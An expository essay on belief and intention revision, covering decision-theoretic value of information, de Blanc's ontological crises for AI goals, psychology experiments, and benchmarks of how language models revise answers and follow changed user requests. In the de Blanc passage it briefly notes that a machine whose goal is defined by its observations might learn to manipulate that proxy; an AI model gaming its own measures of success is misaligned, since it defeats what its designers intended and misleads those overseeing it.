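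Neth adds that the agent may misunderstand the answer. Take the case where asking is worth 40.5 and booking at once is worth 40. If Rob does whatever he hears, and has a probability ε of hearing "yes" as "no" or the reverse, the value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41ε. Booking at once is therefore better if the chance of mishearing is above about 1.2 per cent.

The result also assumes that the agent values free information, which follows if it maximizes expected value and is certain that it will update by conditioning. According to Neth, agents that give extra weight to the worst outcome sometimes prefer not to learn, because evidence can mislead. An agent may also reasonably doubt that it will condition correctly, because conditioning is NP-hard in general. Any such doubt can make it rational to refuse free information in some situations.

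A Humean could accept all of this, because the robot's ultimate goal, to do what is best for the person, never changes. The robot only corrects its beliefs about what that involves, using the person's choices as evidence. The model assumes that the person knows, at least roughly, what is worth wanting. If the woman is wrong about the value of office, a perfectly obedient assistant will still help her get it.

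### Goals that refer to nothing

A goal can also fail because it refers to something that doesn't exist. Suppose a man's main goal is to please the spirit of a river, and he learns that rivers have no spirits. None of the situations he now considers possible includes the spirit, so he can't rank them by how pleased it is, and the goal no longer guides his choices.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains. He imagines a machine that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers define by the movement of atoms. The machine then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't basic or clearly defined objects. Its new model of the world is better but contains no definition of its goal.

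Defining the goal in terms of what the machine observes would avoid the problem, since its sensors stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want the machine to change the world, and its observations are only a proxy for those changes, one it might learn to manipulate.

He proposes that the agent translate its old goal into the new model. Both models consist of a finite number of states, with probabilities for how each action changes the state and for what the agent observes. The method has four steps:

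1. The agent considers a translation φ, which matches each new state with a probability distribution over the old ones, and a second translation in the other direction.
2. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the prediction back. It compares this with what the new model predicts directly. It does the same starting from the old model, and also compares what the two models predict it will observe.
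3. It adds up all the differences and looks for the pair of translations with the smallest total. De Blanc measures each difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.
4. It gives each new state s the average value of the old states that correspond to it:

U′(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) · U(o)

Here U(o) is the value of the old state o, and φ(o | s) is the probability with which φ matches s to o. The matching does not depend on the names of the states. If the two models have the same structure, each state is matched to its exact counterpart, and if their structures are almost the same, the match should be almost exact.

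De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor actually has five places. He ran a program ten times from random starting points, and the best translation it found was as follows.

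| Place in the new corridor | Corresponding place in the old corridor | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. But this case is easy because the agent can see when it has reached the end. If its goal had been to stand at the second place, the same translation would give the new second place a value of 1 and the middle place a value of about one half. Whether those values are right depends on why anyone wanted the agent to stand there. If the reason was that the second place was under a lamp, it makes little sense to give the middle place half the value. The translation can't take the reason into account because it uses only what the two models predict.

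De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It takes too much computation for large models, and it doesn't cover continuous models, models with different time steps, or an agent whose sensors have changed. The search can also settle on a translation that is better than its near neighbors but not the best.

The method also can't lead an agent to conclude that its goal was a mistake, because it matches every new state to some mixture of old ones and so gives every new state a value. In the man's old model, the spirit's anger caused floods. The translation would probably match "the spirit is angry" with whatever now predicts floods, and he would then work on flood control. This might be a sensible successor to his old goal, but he might equally decide that he had been serving nothing and stop. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values in such cases, partly because a machine meant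 to serve human values may need to do it the same way.

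## Testing how people and machines revise

Psychologists have run many experiments in which people learn that something they believed or planned on was wrong. In such an experiment, an observer can treat a postulate as a prediction, varying one thing and checking whether the person's beliefs or plans change as the postulate requires. The table applies four requirements to the woman who intends to catch the nine o'clock train.

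| Requirement | What the observer varies | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the news | Whether she hears that the train is not running | She hears it and still believes that the train is running |
| She drops nothing without need | Whether the news conflicts with her other beliefs and plans | She gives up a belief or plan that she could have kept |
| The result is coherent | Whether two of her plans still fit together after the news | She goes on intending both, though she believes she can't do both |
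| Wording makes no difference | Which of two logically equivalent sentences she hears | She ends up with different beliefs |

Needless loss is the hardest of these to test. If the news contradicts nothing the agent believes, dropping any belief is a failure. If it contradicts something, the AGM postulates allow almost any result for a single revision, so the observer must either use a more specific theory, such as Dalal's, or compare her responses to several pieces of news. Needless loss is easier to test for plans, because the observer can check whether each plan she dropped still fits with the others. If one does, she has violated P5.

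Most experimenters tell people to accept the new information, so their results can't show whether people would accept it on their own. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people often reject, ignore or reinterpret facts that conflict with their beliefs.

### The rule or the fact

Elio and Pelletier (1997), in *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, gave students a general rule, a particular fact and a conclusion that followed from them, and then contradicted the conclusion. In one problem, the rule was that if an ancient ruin has a force field, aliens called Pylons live there. The fact was that no Pylons live in the tallest ruin, and the conclusion was that it has no force field. The students were then told that it does have one, and chose among ready-made sets of revised beliefs, all of which included this new information.

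In the first experiment, 120 students solved two such problems each, half of them with science-fiction stories and half with letters and nonsense syllables. They gave up only the fact in 22 per cent of cases and only the rule in 38 per cent. In the other 40 per cent, they gave up the rule and became unsure of the fact. But two of the three options involved giving up the rule, so students choosing at random would have given it up two thirds of the time.

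In the third experiment, which gives clearer evidence, 35 students read that if a university photography club gets money from student fees and also charges dues, it admits non-students. The club does both, but its by-laws exclude non-students. The students could reject either the rule or at least one of the two facts about money, and they rejected the rule in 82 per cent of their choices.

Gärdenfors recommended keeping the rule and doubting the observations, at least when the rule is a law of nature. Elio and Pelletier reply that a rule may only summarize observations, so it makes sense to keep the observations and doubt the rule. They also report later work by Elio in which people gave up causal claims, promises and definitions with different degrees of readiness, though all had the form "if p then q". The instructions may also have affected the results. In the first experiment, people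 were told that the old information contained no mistakes and that the world had not changed. Those statements can't both be strictly true if the new information contradicts the old, and allowing an exception to the rule is the easiest way to reconcile them.

Other problems in the third experiment chained two rules. In the train example, the rules would be that if the timetable lists the train, it is running, and that if it is running, the woman will arrive by noon. The new information would be that the train isn't running. In 81 per cent of their choices, the students became unsure of the last conclusion, although they could have kept it without contradiction. Doyle's reason maintenance system would do the same, because the conclusion has lost its only support.

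Elio and Pelletier also tested four formal definitions of minimal change, including Dalal's. In one problem, students start with the belief that four sentences are either all true or all false, then learn that the first is true and the last two are false. Under Dalal's definition, the second must be false, because that requires only one change from "all false", while making it true would require two changes from either starting possibility. When the alternative was to leave the second sentence undecided, 6 per cent of the students chose Dalal's answer. Almost none of the students gave answers that matched any one definition on all five problems.

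When told that one of two combinations of facts held, about 40 per cent of the students in the last experiment marked every fact as uncertain. This answer is hard to defend on any theory, because it leaves out the connection between the facts, which was all the students had been told. Elio and Pelletier suspect that the students meant it as shorthand.

Wording also made a difference. In an earlier experiment, Elio and Pelletier told people "p if and only if q" and then p, and about 72 per cent concluded q. Only 44 per cent did when the first statement was the equivalent "either p and q are both true or both are false", set in a science-fiction story, though the story may account for part of the gap. In both versions, p was consistent with the first statement, so AGM requires everyone to conclude q.

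All these people were revising sentences that an experimenter had asked them to accept a minute earlier. Elio and Pelletier point out that accepting a sentence this way is not the same as believing it. A woman who has caught the same train for years may be slower to conclude that the timetable has exceptions than someone who has just been asked to accept the timetable.

### Looking for an explanation

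People who encounter a contradiction usually want to know how it came about. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on this, with about 60 people in each, for *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* In one example, participants learned that worried people find it hard to concentrate, and then that a particular worried person had no trouble concentrating. A typical explanation was that some people have good ways of coping with worry.

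In the first experiment, people wrote their own explanations, and 83 per cent of those the researchers could classify changed the rule instead of the fact. In the second, people revised their beliefs after receiving an explanation, and 86 per cent of the revisions were of the same broad kind. Vasileiou and colleagues call these revisions non-minimal because a rule contains more information than a fact. They acknowledge that dropping either one is equally acceptable under the classical theory of belief bases, so these two results don't conflict with it.

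The third experiment is a better test because it replaced each rule with several specific cases, which made it possible to count changes. In the simplest problems, one change would have restored consistency, but people made 2.14 on average. In the most complex problems, two changes would have been enough, but people made 3.81 on average. Overall, people changed more than they had to in 67 per cent of their revisions.

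One response is that these people were irrational. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, takes this view of counterexamples to AGM in general, since the postulates describe rational revision, not what people actually do. This response seems right for the people who changed their conclusion with the wording. It is less convincing here because the participants had received an explanation as well as the contradictory fact. If coping strategies help one worried person concentrate, they probably help others, so someone who accepts the explanation has a reason to doubt several cases at once.

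The woman's outdated timetable is a similar case because it also gave her a reason to doubt her return train. AGM can represent such a result by treating the explanation as part of the new information, but it has no step in which the agent looks for an explanation. That step may be the most useful one for planning the rest of the day.

### More money for a failing project

Someone can accept that a project is going badly and still continue with it. The management researcher Staw (1974) studied this in an experiment, which he published in 1976 as *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) describe the experiment in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*. People played the part of a business executive making a series of investments. Staw varied whether they had made the first investment themselves and whether it had turned out well. They were most likely to commit more to the earlier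 choice when they had made it themselves and it had gone badly. Researchers call this escalation of commitment.

Later studies found similar behavior in finance, marketing and large building projects, but attempts to repeat the original experiment have had mixed results. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 people, who put more money into the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw. Personal responsibility may well make people persist, but Staw's experiment doesn't show it reliably.

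Where people do escalate, at least three things could be going on:

- They still believe that the division will recover, so they haven't corrected the belief.
- They believe it is failing but haven't reconsidered their intention to support it.
- They have a further goal, such as showing that their first decision was sound, and more funding serves that goal.

The first is a failure to accept the news, and the second is a failure of intention revision. The third need not be either, though it may still be bad for the company. Asking people to forecast each division's earnings before they divide the money could help separate the three explanations. If their forecasts were accurate and they still gave a large amount to the failing division, that would count against the first explanation.

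Barkett and colleagues reran the experiment with OpenAI's language model o4-mini in place of the human investors. The model had $20 million to split between two divisions. It showed no escalation, giving a division that had done badly an average of $4.65 million when it had chosen that division earlier and $5.18 million when a predecessor had made the choice.

In another version, the prompt cast the model as a finance director who had championed one division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, and had a divorce and a child's tuition to pay for. The model now gave that failing division an average of 69 per cent of a $50 million budget. But these details gave the character personal reasons to want the division to survive, so the result could reflect a different goal as easily as a refusal to accept the facts.

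### When language models should change an answer

A widely used starting point for language models is Belief-R, a dataset that Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, based on earlier experiments with people. A model first reads that if a woman has an essay to finish she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. It should conclude that she will study there. Then it reads one more sentence:

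- If the sentence is that she will study there if the library stays open, the model should become unsure, because the library might close.
- If the sentence is that she will study there if she has textbooks to read, the model should keep its conclusion, because this is just another reason to go.

Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models on cases where they should change their first answer and cases where they should keep it, then averaged their accuracy on the two kinds. The best scored about 50 per cent, which a model could also reach by never changing a correct first answer. Models that did better on one kind of case usually did worse on the other, and asking them to reason step by step made little difference.

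The library case is an odd test of revision, however, because the new sentence, taken literally, contradicts nothing. It still follows that the woman will study there, so under AGM the model must keep that conclusion. Belief-R marks that answer wrong because most people take the new sentence to add a condition.

A later test, *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026), changes the evidence more explicitly by adding, removing or contradicting a single premise. It measures separately how often a model keeps an outdated answer and how often it changes one that is still correct. Qwen3-4B, a small model, answered 65 per cent of the questions correctly before the edit and 45 per cent after. Where it had been right and should have changed its answer, it kept the old one 60 per cent of the time. It never changed an answer that it should have kept. Phi-4-mini scored 95 per cent before the edit and 85 per cent after.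 The test gave each of these models only 20 problems, so the figures are rough.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, found the opposite error with a larger set of problems. Their simplest task is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so the answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority. The answer is still B, but ten open-weight models (which anyone can download) gave it only 46.7 per cent of the time on average. When another candidate had the highest score, so that the answer should have changed, they were right 93.1 per cent of the time.

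The models seem to have treated the loss of one reason as a reason against B. A reason maintenance system would have kept B as the answer because of the score. Letting the models write a short explanation first raised the figure from 46.7 to 74.5 per cent. Telling five of them to review the remaining evidence added 8.6 points on this task but only 3.2 on average across four tasks.

Both studies tested Qwen3-4B, so the kind of model can't fully explain why one found too little change and the other too much. The form of the correction probably matters, although AGM treats the two forms used here as the same contraction. Dhanda showed the models a revised set of premises, whereas Park and colleagues left the old premises in the conversation and told the models to withdraw one.

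### When users change their requests

An assistant also has to notice when its user wants something else. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned 125 tasks in programming, mathematics and other fields into conversations in which the user replaces some requirements and withdraws others. They included a withdrawn requirement only if following it would change the grade. The table shows how often three of the eight models they tested solved a task completely.

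| Model | Final request given at once | Final request reached after many changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2% | 26.4% |

The average score was 0.778 for a single request and 0.469 for conversations with changes. The length of the conversations doesn't explain the drop, since the average was 0.734 in a control with just as many turns but no changes.

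In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) found smaller losses with six changes per conversation. GPT 5.5's score fell from 99.0 to 80.5 per cent on school mathematics and from 86 to 80 per cent on software repairs. Users also revealed details gradually and switched tasks, so only part of the loss comes from failing to revise.

These tests resemble the case in which the woman's meeting was yesterday, because the old request no longer has a purpose. Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, tested the equivalent of a cancelled train. Partway through a task, they disabled a function the model needed but left another route to the goal. The models often recognized which function a situation called for but had trouble forming and carrying out a backup plan.

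### A changed belief or a changed goal

None of these tests observes a belief or a goal directly. Wilie and colleagues define a model's belief as what it currently treats as true in the conversation, and they infer it from the model's answers. This may be enough for a question with a correct answer, but not to explain why an agent abandons or keeps a plan, because actions depend on both beliefs and goals.

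Suppose attending the meeting is worth $100 to the woman, the ticket costs $60, and she is 90 per cent sure that the meeting is today. Going is worth 0.9 × 100 − 60 = $30, so she goes. If she becomes only 40 per cent sure, going is worth −$20 and she stays home. If she remains 90 per cent sure but now values the meeting at $50, going is worth −$15 and she also stays home. Someone who sees only that she stayed home can't tell whether she became less sure of the date or now values the meeting less.

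A second choice could help the observer judge how confident she is that the meeting is today. The observer lets her choose between winning $10 if the meeting is today and winning $10 if a coin lands heads. She should bet on the meeting if she is 90 per cent confident, and on the coin if she is 40 per cent confident. This works only if she wants the $10 equally in both cases and has no reason to hide what she thinks.

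An observer can ask a language model whether it accepts a correction, but the answer is only more behavior to interpret. A model might agree that the user has withdrawn a request and then act on it anyway. Zhang and colleagues came close to testing this when they gave a model the exact list of current requirements along with the old conversation. Its average score rose from 0.367 to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 for a single request. Having the correct requirements was therefore not enough, but the scores don't show whether the model overlooked the list, misapplied it or was still pursuing the earlier request.

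Park and colleagues blocked their models' access to parts of the conversation to test which parts the models used. On the task with the candidates, blocking the original evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 points in cases where the answer should have stayed the same, which suggests that the models were using that evidence. The other tasks showed no consistent pattern. Park and colleagues conclude that a model may not have reconsidered its answer, whether it repeats the answer or changes it.

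## Why intention revision has been studied less than belief revision

By 2010, belief revision had been an active field for about 25 years, but Grant and colleagues knew of only three papers that dealt directly with intention revision. Georgeff and Rao (1995) examined some problems in the logic of intention revision but did not propose general postulates. Van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge gave procedures for changing an agent's mental state, and a logic to describe them, in *Towards a theory of intention revision* (2007). Shoham (2009) discussed the subject briefly.

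In 2024, Motamed and colleagues still contrasted the "enormous amount of literature" on belief revision with the smaller amount of attention paid to intention revision, for which they listed twelve works. Two of these appeared before 2007, eight between 2007 and 2012, and two later. Four belong to the line of work from Shoham's 2009 paper to the 2020 theory of van Zee and colleagues, and Michael Wooldridge wrote or co-wrote three of the others. In 2016, van Zee and Doder noted a recent increase in work on intention revision, but the six papers they cited all dated from 2007 to 2011, so the increase may already have ended.

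The list of twelve includes some papers that are not mainly about intention revision, such as Cohen and Levesque's 1990 article, whose main purpose was to define intention, and a 2008 paper by Emiliano Lorini and Andreas Herzig on when an intention leads to an attempt. But it leaves out Georgeff and Rao's paper and a 1993 paper by Cawsey, Galliers and others called "Revising Beliefs and Intentions", which Motamed and colleagues cite in their 2026 work on groups.

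Citation counts show a similar imbalance. The 1985 article by Alchourrón and colleagues had 1,826 citations on its publisher's page in April 2024. The 2007 paper had 37 in mid-2026 according to Crossref, which registers scholarly publications and counts the references between them. Age explains only a little of the difference, since the 1985 article averaged about 47 citations a year and the 2007 paper about two.

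These counts are a rough guide at best. Crossref counts a citation only if the publisher has supplied the reference list, and much of the work on intentions appeared at conferences, where coverage is patchier. The 1985 article is also the standard reference for postulates of any kind, so papers on intention revision add to its total. Citations of the 2007 paper may come from work on other topics. The MaRDI portal, a catalogue of mathematical research, lists "Arbitrary arrow update logic", which concerns changes in knowledge, among the items related to the 2007 paper.

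### Intentions can't be revised alone

Only one explanation comes from researchers writing about the gap itself. Van der Hoek and colleagues write that perhaps the most important reason is that intentions are so closely connected with other mental states, especially beliefs about the future and the agent's own abilities. Grant and colleagues repeated this explanation in 2010.

Attempts to formalise intention revision fit this explanation. A model of how the woman revises her belief about the train requires only a few sentences that can be true or false. Modelling how she revises her intention to catch it also requires times, actions, preconditions and a way to separate what will happen anyway from what will happen because she plans it. In 2010, Icard, Pacuit and Shoham could take their account of belief revision from AGM, but they made a mistake about what is possible at which time, and others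 did not repair the logic until 2015.

Still, a theorist doesn't have to solve both problems at once. Grant and colleagues assumed an "update oracle" that revises the agent's beliefs in a single step, and worked only on the rest of the problem. Van Zee and colleagues revised strong beliefs first, without considering the intentions. Theorists could have taken either approach after about 1990, when AGM and a formal theory of intention were both in print. The connection with belief makes intention revision harder, but it doesn't explain why so little work on it appeared in the following decade and a half.

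The problem would be harder if intentions could also influence beliefs. In *Intention Guided Belief Revision*, Cleaver and Sattar let an agent choose between possible revisions of its beliefs by comparing their effects on its intentions. Gärdenfors had recommended keeping the beliefs with the most explanatory power, but Cleaver and Sattar argue that intentions are a better guide for a system whose main purpose is to act.

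Suppose the woman learns that either the train is not running or the meeting is not today, but she doesn't know which. If she gives up her belief about the train, she has to find a bus, but if she gives up her belief about the date, she loses the whole plan. If she let her intentions guide her, she might conclude that the train is not running. The AGM postulates allow this, since they don't determine which belief was mistaken. But she would be choosing what to believe because it suits her plans, which is close to the wishful thinking that the 2020 theory was designed to prevent.

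### The early logics were hard to build on

Most formal work on intention started from Cohen and Levesque, who defined intention in terms of beliefs and persistent goals. Van Zee and colleagues call Cohen and Levesque's approach "rather complicated" and report that Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown called it "the road to hell" in a 2008 textbook. Because of this complexity, Van Zee and colleagues write, researchers never investigated the logic's mathematical properties, such as whether it has a complete set of axioms, whether a program can always decide if one statement follows from others, and how much computation that would take.

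A theory of revision needs this kind of information because a program can't test whether beliefs and intentions are coherent unless it can decide whether a set of sentences is consistent. Proving a representation theorem also requires knowing which sets of situations the language can describe.

Van Zee and colleagues criticize the logic in this way but don't say that it caused the shortage of work on revision, so that causal link is an inference. Later work gives it some support, since the 2020 theory uses a logic with complete axioms and the 2024 theory uses one in which a program can always decide coherence. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2017), in *BDI logics for BDI architectures*, saw research on intention as more generally isolated and argued that it should be better connected to automated planning, reasoning about actions, and belief revision.

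However, Rao and Georgeff published a simpler logic soon afterwards, in 1991, and according to van Zee and colleagues, none of the later BDI logics adopted Cohen and Levesque's definition. Grant and colleagues' model needs hardly any logic of intention, because it stores beliefs as ordinary sentences and adds values and costs. No technical obstacle seems to have prevented anyone from developing it in the early 1990s.

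The complexity of Cohen and Levesque's logic may have mattered less than an omission in their theory. The theory allows an agent to give up a goal for reasons other than success or impossibility, but as van Zee and colleagues point out, it doesn't analyze those reasons. A theory of intention revision would have to begin with that analysis.

### No agreed standard

Suppose the woman hears that a coach would get her to the meeting just as well as the train and costs $5 less. On Bratman's view, she should probably not stop to compare them. Under the postulates for minimal change, she keeps her plan to take the train because she can still catch it. In Grant and colleagues' model, she switches to the coach. If she learns instead that the meeting was yesterday, she still takes the train under the minimal-change postulates but stays at home in Grant and colleagues' model, which is based on benefit.

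Part of the disagreement over the coach comes from asking different questions, so it doesn't by itself show that researchers avoided the subject because they couldn't agree on the right answer. Bratman asks when an agent should think again, Grant and colleagues ask what it should choose after thinking, and the postulates for minimal change describe what it should keep once it has chosen. One theory can combine several of these standards, as Grant and colleagues did when they put benefit first and used closeness to the old intentions to break ties. The disagreement over yesterday's meeting is deeper, because the postulates for minimal change leave out goals.

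Researchers have disagreed about belief revision too. They have argued for decades about recovery, Darwiche and Pearl's second postulate, and whether there must be one correct result, and these arguments led to more papers. Beliefs, unlike intentions, can be judged by whether they are true, but the AGM postulates do not refer to truth.

A more likely obstacle is that intention revision had no common starting point. Belief revision had a list of postulates from 1985, so anyone who disliked one could identify it and propose a replacement. Intention revision had no comparable list until 2010, when two appeared, one based on benefit and the other on coherence. They had so little in common that criticisms of one did not apply to the other. This explanation is partly circular, since a field with more researchers would probably have produced a list sooner.

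### Choosing afresh

According to van Zee and colleagues, the dominant view among philosophers before the 1980s was that beliefs and desires are enough to explain action, and this view was also common in decision theory and artificial intelligence. If it is right, an agent has no intentions to revise, because it can choose again each time it learns something new.

On one view, an intention is a special kind of belief. To intend to catch the nine o'clock train is to believe that you will catch it, perhaps because of that very belief. If this were right, a theory of belief revision would already cover intentions, though it would have to deal with the case of Dudley, who believes that he will save Nell and so loses his reason to save her.

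Van Zee and colleagues tell this as history and don't use it to explain the gap. It explains the late start well, since AGM appeared two years before Bratman's book, when many theorists would have seen nothing to study in intention revision, but it explains the gap in the 1990s less well. By then the book had been very influential in both philosophy and artificial intelligence.

Belief revision had a similar rival in probability theory, in which an agent learns by conditioning and never needs a separate rule for giving up beliefs. Belief revision flourished anyway, partly because conditioning clearly could not handle news with a probability of zero. Decision theory has no such gap, since an agent with probabilities and utilities for its options can always calculate which is best. The objections to it are that the calculation takes too long and that constant changes of plan upset other people,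 and these are harder to turn into postulates. Grant and colleagues' NP-completeness proof makes the first objection precise, but their own agent still chooses afresh. Of the inferred explanations, competition from decision theory seems the strongest, because it explains both the late start and why revision has such a small role in some later theories.

### Rules written by hand

Every agent program needs some way to handle conflicting tasks. AgentSpeak(L), a programming language that Rao published in 1996, uses functions to select which event to deal with, which plan to use and which intention to work on next, but leaves the programmer to write them. In CAN, another agent programming language, the programmer writes a condition for each plan. With rules like these, a company can get a robot working before logicians have a theory of how it should handle conflicts.

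Van Zee and colleagues introduce the robot Bobby with a story about rules of this sort. The first version of Bobby sets out to buy beer, turns back when somebody tells it to clean the house, and is about to start mopping when a friend asks it to clear the snow off his car. Van Zee and colleagues suggest that it never finishes anything because it keeps its tasks in a stack and always works on the newest. The second version, which shops too late, may keep them in a queue, and the third can't change its schedule.

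The story is invented and shows only that simple rules can fail. Each rule is easy to write, but each update fixes the last complaint and causes another. If programmers really worked this way, they would have had good reason to want a general theory.

The history of belief revision also counts against this explanation. Programmers had rules for updating databases and tracking the reasons for beliefs long before 1985, and those rules helped to create the theory instead of making it unnecessary. Rules for intentions may be harder to generalize, since a sensible rule for a calendar could be a terrible one for a rescue robot. That would explain why they didn't lead to a theory, but it is a guess.

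### Work under other names

The imbalance looks smaller if one counts research that isn't labelled intention revision. Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque published their theory of goal change in 2005, but it isn't among Grant and colleagues' three papers or the twelve from 2024. Motamed and colleagues cite Khan and Lespérance's work on prioritized goals and Leask's thesis on GROVE as examples of how to represent intentions, but both works also describe how an agent should adapt when its circumstances change.

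Replanning and plan repair are probably the largest bodies of related work. When the train is cancelled, a program that replans discards the remaining steps and searches for a new route from wherever the woman is. A program that repairs plans tries to keep what it can, for instance by replacing the train with a bus and keeping her afternoon plans unchanged. Both kinds of program add a new intention in place of the failed one, which the postulates for minimal change forbid. They would find Bobby another time to shop, for example. But they normally take the goal as given, so they cannot decide that yesterday's meeting no longer justifies the journey.

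Existing work on replanning and scheduling offers particular methods, whereas a theory of revision states conditions that every acceptable method should meet. Motamed and colleagues made this point about groups of agents in 2026. They cited work on replanning, scheduling and recognizing intentions among several agents, but found no principled framework for how revision should work.

Goal reasoning is the study of how agents select and manage their goals, which replanning leaves fixed. Khan and Lespérance's agent can resume an inactive goal, which the 2020 postulates don't provide for, but it has no false beliefs to correct.

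Theories of preference change come closest to describing the case in which the meeting was never worth attending. But Lang and van der Torre's theory includes no schedule or commitments, so it doesn't cover the cab the woman has booked or the colleague who is expecting her.

A fair comparison would also have to count work related to belief revision, including reason maintenance, database updating and much of probability theory. Intention revision would probably still be less studied, but mainly in its theory. Engineers have many ways to make a program change its plans, but few postulates for judging whether it has changed them well.
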